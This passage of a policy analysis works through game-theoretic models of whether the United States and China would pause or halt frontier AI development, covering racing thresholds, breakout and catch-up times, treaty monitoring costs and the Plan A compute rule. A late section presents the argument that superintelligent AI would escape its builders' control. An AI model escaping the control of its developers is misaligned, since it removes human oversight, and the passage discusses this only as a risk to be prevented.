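As the gap widens, the leading state becomes more willing to pause because it has little left to gain. At a gap of 0.2, racing against a paused rival would raise its chance of winning from 88% to 97%, but 15% of its wins would end in catastrophe. It does better to pause even if *C* is 0, meaning a catastrophe is no worse than losing. The trailing state is much more tempted to race, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A mutual pause needs both states, so whether it can hold depends on the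 trailing state's threshold, which rises with the gap.

### Is racing most likely near parity?

Roussel and colleagues also work out when a state would pause even though its rival goes on racing. Combining the two kinds of threshold produces four possible situations, which they call worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so each state pauses if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it. In Preemption, both race and nothing else is stable. The formulas give these ranges of *C* for the same winner-takes-all case:

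| Gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

The paper's formulas only partly support its claim that Preemption is "dominant at near-parity", where it says the temptation to sprint peaks. Near parity, a mutual race is stable over the widest range of costs, up to 8.86, because neither state dares to pause alone. But Preemption means that a race is the only stable outcome, and at parity that holds only up to a cost of 1.59. This limit is highest, at about 3.1, when the gap is about 0.13. For the trailing state, the cost needed to resist the temptation to sprint is lowest at parity and rises as the gap widens.

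Suppose both governments put *C* at 2. If they are level, they can sign a pause and neither has a reason to break it. At a gap of 0.1, the trailing state would break it, and both would race. At 0.2, the leading state would pause anyway and the trailing state would try to pass it. If both put *C* at 5, level states could either pause or race, but at a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 they would certainly pause, because the leading state would pause whatever its rival did and the trailing state would then prefer to pause as well.

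A wider gap therefore makes a pause harder between moderately worried governments and more secure between very worried ones. The remark about parity is a fair warning about mistrust, since evenly matched rivals need the most reassurance that the other will stop. But it is a poor guide to when a verified treaty would work, because such a treaty provides that reassurance.

The results also depend on the numbers chosen for the model. If losing costs 0.7 instead of 1, the cost needed for a pause at parity falls from 1.59 to 0.81. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, it falls to 0.76. The 15% risk is harder to defend. It comes from surveys that asked AI researchers how likely very bad outcomes were, without asking them to compare a race with a pause. In the formulas, the same 15% also sets the speed a state gains by racing, though nothing in the real world ties the two together. If racing had only a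 5% risk and a correspondingly small gain in speed, a pause at parity would need a cost of 2.93, and at a gap of 0.1 the trailing state would need 4.75.

### A pause that leaves the race running

Roussel and colleagues describe the pause in their model as temporarily stopping to maximise safety, but it differs from a halt because one state still wins in their payoffs. If both states pause at a gap of 0.2, the leading state gets superintelligence 88% of the time, with no risk. The leading state unsurprisingly agrees to this, but the trailing state is being asked to accept a probable loss.

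This is closer to a careful joint slowdown than to a halt. We can test how much the difference matters by assuming that nobody wins and each state gets 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat, with everything else unchanged.

| Gap | Leading state, if somebody still wins | Trailing state, if somebody still wins | Leading state, if nobody wins | Trailing state, if nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
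| 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | 2.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | any cost | 3.56 | 2.23 | any cost |

Each number is again the cost above which a state stops if the other does. The two states have changed places, as in the footrace. Under a real halt, the leading state agrees only if it is quite afraid, while the trailing state agrees readily. But if Chinese leaders thought a halt was a trap and valued it at only 0.2, they would agree at a gap of 0.2 only if the cost were above about 2.1.

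The finding that a wider gap makes the leading state more willing to stop applies to agreements that let it arrive first, but more slowly and carefully. It doesn't support the claim that the United States would accept a freeze more readily as its lead grew. Under a freeze, the two states' thresholds still move in opposite directions as the gap widens, but the American threshold rises and the Chinese one falls.

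Even for a slowdown, the trailing state's reluctance may matter less than its threshold suggests. At a gap of 0.5, racing alone would raise its chance of winning from 0.7% to 2.9%. If *C* is 1, this is worth about 0.014 points to it, compared with 0.17 points at a gap of 0.1. It would still prefer to race, but only slightly, so a small concession could change its mind.

The RAND model, extended to unequal countries, differs from Roussel's at very wide gaps because any country that accelerates brings on the shared harm, even if it loses. In Roussel's model, a state that races and loses does no harm, so a state with almost no hope of winning can race at almost no risk. That assumption fits a Chinese programme that never gets near superintelligence. But Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might later build its own system, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous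 the more the eventual loser's precautions matter. If a losing programme is dangerous too, the trailing state has more reason to stop than Roussel's thresholds suggest.

### Whether a larger catastrophe deters anyone

In the RAND and KU Leuven models, a large enough loss makes mutual restraint possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds the opposite. In its model, two identical players race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, and a catastrophe would hit both equally.

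Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100 points, each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and there is a 20% chance of catastrophe whoever deploys. A player that deploys expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −200. Deploying is better by 80 points, and would be even if the loss were a million, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

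Tan explains the disagreement by noting that Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, while his players are already racing and each expects the other to continue. The models agree about the second situation, since in the RAND model too, a country should accelerate if its rival has, however large *c* is. The size of the catastrophe affects a state's choice only if its own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely, which requires the rival to stop too.

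Tan's model has no gap because its players are identical, but a gap weakens his result. At parity in Roussel's model, a state that pauses while its rival races wins only 18% of the time, so its caution hardly affects the outcome. At a gap of 0.2, a leading state that pauses alone still wins 62% of the time. Its caution then removes most of the danger, so it would pause alone at a cost of only 1.35. A clear leader can reduce the risk by itself until its rival catches up.

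Roussel and colleagues also treat *C* as one number that both governments know. Abraham and colleagues make a similar assumption and list differing perceptions among the things to add to their model. In practice, each government has its own estimate and has to guess the other's. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, argues that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. It judges from the major powers' investment and rhetoric that the perceived cost has not yet risen far enough. Most of its evidence comes from the United States and Europe. Yet in its own model, whether a pause holds depends on the trailing state's estimate, so polls of Americans provide little evidence about the threshold that matters.

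### Playing more than once

States in these models choose once, while real governments can watch each other and change course. Abraham and colleagues try a version with many rounds, each with some chance that the technology arrives. Between rounds, countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. With the earlier invented numbers and *c* set at 10, accelerating alone gains a country 14 points when the technology arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, restraint holds when a careful country earns at least 1.6 points a round more than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 14 more. Restraint is therefore harder when the technology seems close. Even the easier condition is demanding, since a country that accelerates would normally earn more in the meantime. The threat of permanent retaliation can help if countries earn more each round from mutual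 restraint than from mutual acceleration.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the gap change over time. Two companies can each change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than that maximum. When the best AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, though they note that the companies in their model care only about lost profits, not wider harm.

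In the model, companies always race when the danger is low. At a middling level of danger, racing and restraint can both last. Above that, restraint remains stable but unconditional racing does not. The middle range runs from a disaster rate of 0.5 to 1 if safety advances at half of full speed and a company's profits rise at rate 2 with its own progress and fall at rate 1 with its rival's.

Restraint between unequal companies starts with the follower racing at full speed while the leader slows to the pace of safety research, or pauses if it is already too far ahead of that research. Once the follower catches up, both move at the pace of safety research. Roussel and colleagues would call the first stage Subversion, because the leader holds back while the follower races, but here it is how the two companies reach a tacit agreement.

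The leader holds back only if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In one example, the leader starts at 0.20 and the follower at 0.10. If the follower is going to race forever, the leader gets 0.3396 by waiting for it and then racing, and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it should race at once, though the difference is small. If both would slow down once they were level, the leader should wait. The follower also has a reason to catch up quickly, because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow follower. A leader that is far ahead of safety research races forever and keeps its lead, because by waiting it would lose too much growth and remain exposed to disaster in the meantime.

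This describes Amodei's plan better than a single choice does, and shows that the plan needs a credible Chinese promise to slow down once China catches up. If Chinese companies would keep racing, the United States does better in the middle range not to slow down at all.

*The IAEA Solution* presents another dynamic model, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap is moderate. In Roussel's model, by contrast, the cost needed to make a mutual pause possible is lowest at parity. When an agreement includes sharing, a leader that is barely ahead may have little to offer that its rival wants.

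Fudenberg and Koh also allow for progress that stays hidden until a company releases its model. Suppose both companies are moving at the pace of safety research, which is half of full speed, and one secretly goes back to full speed. If its rival takes a year to find out, the company gains half a year of full-speed progress, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. In the middle range of danger, restraint can last only if the delay before detection is below some limit. When the danger is high enough, restraint can last however long detection takes, because a secret lead isn't worth the added risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a detection delay in its model of a leading and a trailing country, but does not link the size of the lead to the leader's chance of winning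 if the race resumes.

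## How does the gap set the time needed to break out of a halt?

Finding a secret AI programme helps only if there is still time to respond. Suppose the United States and China agree to a halt and China secretly resumes development. China's catch-up time is how long it needs to match the best American model, which the halt keeps from improving. Its breakout time is how long it needs to gain a position that the United States can no longer counter. This may be longer, because matching the American model does not by itself secure such a position. The American response window is the time the United States has to detect the breakout and act before it succeeds. If the breakout takes 12 months and American companies need a month to restart, inspectors have to find the programme within 11 months.

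If the United States cheated, it would not have to catch up first. Its breakout time would be the time it needed to advance from its capabilities at the start of the halt to a lead that China could not counter.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by Texas A&M economist Li Gan, calculates how these times change during a halt and how much monitoring the halt then needs. Its numbers are illustrative. Gan took some of them from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August post by AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. He chose others himself without evidence to guide him, including how much each country values winning. The dates in his results are therefore not forecasts of how long a treaty would last, but they help show which assumptions lengthen or shorten the response window, and by how much.

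### Six months or a year?

Catch-up time matters even without a treaty, because it limits how long the United States could stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a lone American pause would gain around six months. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China depends heavily on diffusion and would have nothing new to copy from a halted leader.

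Gan's formula for catch-up time separates the follower's own research from diffusion. The follower's research closes a fixed amount of the gap, *a*, each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. *G* is the gap when the leader stops.

1. The gap then shrinks by *a* + δ*G* a month, and this slows down as *G* gets smaller.
2. Solving that equation, the gap after *t* months is (*G* + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.
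3. This reaches zero when e^(δ*t*) = 1 + δ*G*/*a*. If *u* stands for δ*G*/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day of the halt, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/δ.

The lag gives one more equation. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it was moving at *a* + δ*G* a month, so its lag was *G*/(*a* + δ*G*) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. For a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, this ratio has to be 2, which makes *u* about 3.9 and δ about 0.13 a month. Diffusion then supplies about 80% of the follower's progress on the day of the halt. With the gap set at 100 points, the catch-up goes like this:

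| Months after the leader stops | Gap left | Own research closes, per month | Diffusion closes, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months but takes another six months to close the rest, because by then it has little left to copy.

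Gan took the 12 months as an input from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to the share of progress that diffusion must supply. That share would have to be 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. Nobody has measured the share directly.

With no diffusion, the constant-speed formula gives a catch-up time equal to the lag, so MIRI's six months is about right if Chinese companies could keep up their present pace after the Americans stopped. That seems too pessimistic, because diffusion probably accounts for much of their progress. The AI Futures Project's figure of a year is a reasonable guess, not a measurement.

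Gan also simulates how much a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He assumes that racing at full speed carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, counting both countries' programmes. If the leader stops alone for 12 months and works on safety, the chance falls to 29%. If both countries stop for 12 months, it falls to 27%, which is hardly better. The advantage of an agreement is that it can last longer, and a 24-month halt by both cuts the chance to 7%. This assumes that the danger ends when the first country reaches AI better than top human experts. If the other country's programme continues after that point, the chance after a 24-month halt is 79%.

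Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China halted without enforcing the halt in other countries, the next closest developer would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years.

### Why the window shrinks while the gap stands still

While both countries keep a halt, neither model improves and the gap stays the same, but companies continue to install chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling a country's research compute doubles the speed of its research. Under these assumptions, a follower that broke out after a year could do its own research twice as fast as on the first day of the halt, and after two years four times as fast.

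Under the constant-speed formula, which gives a rough estimate, doubling *a* halves *u* and cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. Quadrupling *a* cuts it to about five. Gan's full model also lets the follower speed up during the catch-up. It gives a catch-up time of 8.61 months for a breakout that starts 12 months into the halt and 5.74 months for one that starts 24 months in. If the halt goes on long enough, the catch-up time approaches zero.

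A treaty that fixed its inspection schedule on the first day could therefore fail later. A rule that inspectors must find any secret programme within a year would be good enough at the start. But if the follower broke out at month 12 and inspectors found the programme ten months later, they would have met the deadline, yet the follower would have passed the frozen frontier more than a month earlier.

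Negotiators could avoid this by keeping the halt short. If the leader will resume development in ten months, a follower that needs 12 months cannot catch up before then, even if nobody finds its programme. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also recommends a fixed period, but a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development at the end, so the halt might continue past that date. MIRI's halt could last decades. A series of short halts might not give the same protection, because each renewal would begin with more compute than the last. Gan does not work out what happens when the parties keep renewing.

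He assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which may be too fast for a real halt. If nobody can train frontier models, companies have one less reason to buy chips, though they would still need them to serve customers. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement in his example would end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

He also assumes that a follower that breaks out runs its whole normal research programme in secret. That would be difficult under Plan A or the MIRI draft, because most of the follower's chips would be in declared buildings with foreign inspectors. A programme with a hundredth of the follower's research compute would do its own research at a tenth of the speed. The constant-speed formula then gives a catch-up time of about 28 months instead of 12, even if the small programme could copy as well as a whole industry.

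Kokotajlo makes a similar argument in the full transcript of his July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks that large data centres hold about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress, and that any compute that stayed hidden would be too small to pose much of a threat within a couple of years, though it could over decades. Anyone who believes a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should also believe that the big companies could get there in months, and should be more alarmed about having no agreement.

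So the response window depends more on the number of hidden chips than on the country's total, as long as inspectors stay in the declared buildings. If a government expelled the inspectors and used all its chips, the other side would notice at once, and the window would depend on total compute again.

### How much monitoring a halt needs

A window is worth something only if inspectors are likely to find a breakout before it closes, and both countries have to think that the inspectors are worth paying for. Gan puts numbers on this with a game in which each country either halts or advances. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, of which it expects half when the two are evenly matched. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both halt, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Halting costs 0.2 and developing AI costs 0.8. If both halt, each therefore expects 0.9 × (1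 + 2) − 0.2, which is 2.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and its rival never answers | 3.2 |
| Both halt | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1.0. Monitoring can change this because a country that discovers a breakout will restart its own development. Racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible. (The risks in the game are milder than those in Gan's takeoff scenario, and if a race were dangerous enough, a government might prefer to wait.)

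Suppose inspectors find secret programmes at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, and the window is *w* months.

1. A secret programme escapes discovery for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*). It is then worth 3.2. If inspectors find it, the race resumes and it is worth 1.0.
2. Cheating does not pay if 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)) is no more than 2.5. This means that e^(−*mw*) can be at most 1.5/2.2, so *mw* has to be at least 0.383.
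3. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. A halt is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
4. The two conditions are compatible only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, which is 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time starts at 12 months and falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the halt. After that, deterring a breakout costs more than the halt is worth to either country, so they stop paying for deterrence and the race resumes.

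| Months into the halt | Compute, relative to the start | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff of the halt after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 2 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 4 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 8 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 16 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but each country would be left with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it expects from racing.

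This is surprisingly little monitoring. On the first day, inspectors need only a 32% chance of finding a secret programme in time, so a country that did break out would succeed 68% of the time. In the game this is enough to deter cheating, because a country would not risk losing a good agreement at those odds. A real government would probably want much better protection, since its rival might misjudge the odds or care less about the agreement. By the same formulas, a 90% chance of finding the programme within 12 months needs an *m* of 0.19, which costs each country 5.2. That is more than three times what a halt is worth to it, so the two countries could justify enough monitoring to deter cheating but not enough to reliably stop it.

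The end date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If the cost halves, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and the halt lasts until at least month 31.8. The game no longer applies after that, because Gan's halt is planned to last 36 months and a breakout would not have time to succeed before the scheduled restart. If the cost doubles, the critical window is 13.79 months, which is longer than the 12 months available on the first day, so the halt never begins. The halt also ends earlier if the leader needs time to restart its programme. A one-month delay brings the end date forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it forward to month 10.9. The speed of the takeoff has little effect, as the end date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1 if the last stretch to AI better than top human experts takes 36 months instead of 18.

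Gan finds that one treaty term, a commitment by the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, extends the halt without improving detection. The commitment makes the halt safer, so breaking it is less attractive and both countries will give up more to keep it. In his simulation, it cuts the risk during a 36-month halt by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game moves the end date to month 25.5.

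Nobody knows the real cost of monitoring, and 27 is one of the invented figures. The equipment may be fairly cheap. 80,000 Hours summarises the Plan A team's estimate as a few billion dollars for the first verification hardware, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. But in 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they had reviewed needed years of research before use, although inspectors with physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. Gan leaves out the risk that these inspectors may learn secrets a government wants to keep, which some Chinese officials already fear.

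The Plan A team wants to detect violations sooner by publishing what happens in research data centres. Kokotajlo compares this with auditors who visit once a month, after which a company has "a whole month before they come back". If the logs appear online as the work happens, rival companies and foreign governments can read them immediately. This would help detect violations in declared data centres, but not those on undeclared chips.

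### When the rivals are more alike

The follower in Gan's main example does research at only 13% of the speed the leader would reach with the same model, which corresponds to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. It keeps its lag to six months mainly by copying. Gan also tries stronger followers that have the same six-month lag but do more of their own research and need to copy less.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of its progress from diffusion at the start | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the halt holds |
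|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | none | 6.0 | never starts |
| 100% (equal compute) | none | 4.4 | never starts |

A follower that does its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the frontier, and it benefits more from the compute that accumulates during the halt. With equal compute, it covers the six-month lag in 4.4 months because it has more compute now than the leader had at the same stage. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The countries would not pay for this monitoring at the assumed cost, but they would at half the cost, because the critical window would then be 3.45 months.

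Chinese developers seem to have about a tenth of American compute, so China probably has more than the follower in Gan's main example, which has 1.7% of the leader's compute. In Gan's model, a tenth of the compute gives about 32% of the research speed. That puts China between the second and third rows of the table, with a catch-up time of eight or nine months and a halt that lasts between 2.5 and eight months. A wide compute gap therefore makes a halt easier to police. If China built enough chips to close the gap, the United States would have much less time to react.

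With equal models as well as equal compute, the response window disappears, at least as Gan first defines it. Any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. But a lead of one week probably isn't worth much. Whether two equal countries can keep a halt therefore depends on how large a lead would be decisive, which Gan measures in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is enough, the halt cannot start. If the cheater needs nine months, the halt lasts until month 5.7, and if it needs 12, until month 12.4.

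This is a problem for the idea that parity makes a halt easy. The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports that idea, but it leaves out how quickly each side could discover a breach, and equal rivals would need much better inspectors than unequal ones.

A wide gap can also make a halt end sooner. Gan's main example gives each country an even chance in a race, although one starts six months ahead. If the leader would instead win 55% of the time, the follower gets less out of the agreement and has more to gain from breaking out, so the halt ends at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9. Extending his formulas to 65% gives the follower a critical window of about 13.5 months, and the halt cannot start.

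Many American officials would put their country's chances in a race above 65%. A wider lead gives the United States more time to respond to a Chinese breakout, but it also gives China a stronger reason to attempt one. Gan's model does not connect the size of the lead to the odds in a race, so he reports the two effects separately and cannot show which is larger.

The United States could also lengthen the window by slowing China down. Gan estimates that halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. On these numbers, protecting American models and methods from copying would lengthen the window more than moderately tightening chip controls, at least against a follower that depends as heavily on copying as the one in his main example. Gan does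 not estimate what any of these measures would cost, or whether China would still sign a treaty with a country applying them.

### When the leading state breaks out

Most discussion of cheating is about China, but a Chinese government would worry just as much about the United States. Gan's main example covers this only by fixing the window for responding to an American breakout at 12 months for the whole halt, while the window for responding to a Chinese breakout shrinks.

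Growing compute would also speed up an American breakout. Gan replaces the fixed window with the assumption that a secret American programme becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as 12 months at full speed would have produced at the start. China's window then falls to 7.02 months after a year and 3.86 months after two. This makes it shorter than the American window, and the halt ends at month 12.4. If the United States has to make 18 months of progress instead, China's window is long enough that the halt still ends at month 18.9.

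China's safety during a halt therefore depends on how far the United States is from a decisive advantage when the halt begins. Gan's halt begins when AI can already automate the work of machine-learning engineers, and he assumes that another 18 months of full-speed work would produce AI better than top human experts. An earlier halt would leave the United States further from that level. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. This would protect China better than Plan A's second pause, which comes when AI reaches the level of top human experts.

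It is also unclear what China could do with the time. In Gan's game, the country that discovers a breakout restarts and gets back its old share of the race. That is plausible for the United States, which could resume from a stronger position. If China discovered an American breakout six months late and restarted with a tenth of the compute, it would be much worse off than before the treaty. Its realistic responses might be sabotage or the threat of war, and Gan's payoffs include neither.

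The same difference makes a Chinese breakout look less dangerous than the main example suggests. Gan assumes that a follower wins as soon as it passes the frozen frontier. But in his own simulation, if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months, the leader still reaches AI better than top experts first, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. So for China, breakout time could be much longer than catch-up time. The temporary lead would matter if China could use it to do something decisive, such as a crippling cyberattack, before the United States passed it again. If only reaching that level of AI first matters, a breakout by a follower this weak would fail even if nobody ever responded to it.

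### Compute that piles up during a halt

In that simulation, the leader makes 18 months' worth of progress, at its starting pace, in 3.6 months because it restarts with 64 times as much compute. Kokotajlo worries about this even if nobody cheats. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines parties signing a deal in 2029, when they are one year from superintelligence. If the deal broke down in 2033, they might be only a month away, leaving researchers a month for safety work instead of a year.

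Plan A therefore includes a rule meant to make the build-up of compute reversible. If the deal collapses, each side destroys the data centres that the other has built since signing. Plan A suggests two ways to do this without missiles landing near cities. The new chips could stop working without a regular code from the rival country, or each country could put its new data centres where the rival can reach them more easily, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo wants the destruction to be very expensive for both sides, so that no government resorts to it over a tariff dispute, but not so dangerous that it starts a world war.

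Forethought, a research organisation, generally sympathises with Plan A but doubts that this rule would work. Its *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's model uses a milder square-root rule, under which a hundredfold increase in compute speeds up research tenfold and shortens a year to about five weeks. On either assumption, inspectors who needed a few months to find a breakout would be too late.

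Forethought mainly doubts that either government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects the other to strike back. Under Plan A, a country that punishes a cheat by destroying its data centres expects to lose its own in return, which discourages the punishment. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, the punisher would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A president whose companies and voters depended on them would be under enormous pressure to do nothing.

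The gap in compute makes this worse for China. In Plan A, by 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Each also keeps a stored reserve that the rule does not touch, in the pre-deal proportions of 80% and 8%. If both sides destroyed everything new, the American advantage would go from less than two to one back to ten to one. Forethought points out that this would probably reduce China's chance of winning the race that followed. China would therefore give up much more than the United States by enforcing the rule, and an American government thinking of breaking out would know it. As a result, the rule protects the United States against a Chinese breakout better than it protects China against an American one. China would still keep one gain, the research methods published under Plan A.

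Kokotajlo agrees that a government might be unwilling to destroy so much if it thought the cheat would probably turn out safe, and that the cheat would then go ahead. He thinks this would still be better than the present course, because the world would have had several extra years to work on safety, and a government that was really frightened would act. That reply is reasonable for governments that judge the danger well, but his biggest worry about Plan A is that regulators will judge it badly.

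Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), gives a reason to worry less about a fast restart. In its model, danger comes from both each month spent with a dangerous system and each step to a stronger one. A company that resumes with more compute spends less time at the dangerous levels, so an early pause can lower the total risk even if researchers learn nothing from it, but a pause that begins after month 12.8 of the takeoff raises the risk. The result also assumes that moving twice as fast makes each month only twice as dangerous. Kokotajlo argues that people need time to notice and correct mistakes. If he is right, a fast restart would be more dangerous than the paper assumes.

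Forethought prefers to first stop the construction of data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the deal then failed, the race would restart with roughly the old amount of compute, and building more would take time. Governments could also add chips later if they changed their minds, but would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A along these lines. He chose to let compute grow in Plan A because nobody can uninvent a method, and because a safe way of building AI might need ten times as much compute as a dangerous one.

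Freezing the number of chips suits a halt better than it suits Plan A, because a halt does not require extra compute for improving AI. In Gan's model the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze would stop the shrinking. A freeze would also cost chipmakers most of their business and limit how many people could use existing AI. It would leave China with about a tenth of American compute for as long as the treaty lasted, the kind of permanent second place that Chinese strategists say they fear.

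## If both sides fear losing control, does the gap still matter?

A secret breakout is worth attempting only if reaching superintelligence first brings some reward, and some of the strongest supporters of a halt think it would bring none. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one loses everything along with everyone else, and a lead only brings the disaster sooner. On this view, the gap between the United States and China should not affect whether they stop.

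### The suicide race

In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI answer the title question with "Not if they understand the threat." Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group works on AI safety, argued something similar in October 2024 in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's idea of an "entente" in which democracies develop AI quickly, keep chips from their rivals and use the lead to gain military superiority. Tegmark says that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, while in a "suicide race" both lose massively if either one finishes.

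The argument has five steps:

1. Companies will build AI that can do essentially all human thinking work before anyone knows how to control it.
2. Such AI, or the superintelligence that follows it, will escape the control of whoever built it.
3. The country that finishes first will therefore be no better off than the one that finishes second.
4. A lead is then worth nothing, and each country does best if nobody finishes.
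5. Both countries should therefore sign a halt and keep to it, whichever of them is ahead.

The later steps follow easily from the second, so the argument depends on the claim that any builder would almost certainly lose control. Its supporters differ on how certain that is. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, a phrase that could mean a 60% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares call building it "global suicide".

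Tegmark supports the premise mainly by arguing that control research is far behind. Most AI safety work, he writes, trains models not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling human-level AI. He also argues that a company with a secret plan would want to share it, because a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner could control its AI. But a company might still keep its plan secret because sharing it would help competitors sell better products.

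Tegmark draws a stronger conclusion than the MIRI group. He thinks each country should ban uncontrollable AI at home purely out of self-interest, as it bans unsafe drugs, and that the United States and China would then have good reason to press the rest of the world to follow. This would make sense if both governments were certain that whoever built such AI would lose control of it. Neither would need a promise from the other before stopping, because neither would gain anything by continuing.

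But unilateral restraint requires near certainty of catastrophe. In Tan's model, if the prize is worth 100 points and the rival will deploy anyway, going first is five points better than holding back, even at a 95% risk of catastrophe. Tegmark could reply that joining the race brings the catastrophe forward, and that a few more years of life are worth more than five points. That seems right, but a government that fears catastrophe gains much less from stopping if its rival continues, so a halt that binds both countries is easier to justify.

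### When the danger is only probable

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some country might be reckless enough to take the risk if its government saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But they think the evidence rules out those odds.

Most AI researchers do not think the danger is near certain. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, cites the large survey that Scher and colleagues also used. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the average was between 15 and 20%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. These numbers are frightening, but a government that believed them would still expect the winner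 of a race to keep control most of the time.

In the footrace calculation, with the same payoffs as before (100 for a safe win, −300 for a safe loss, −1,000 for losing control and 0 for a halt), the gap matters less as the risk of losing control rises.

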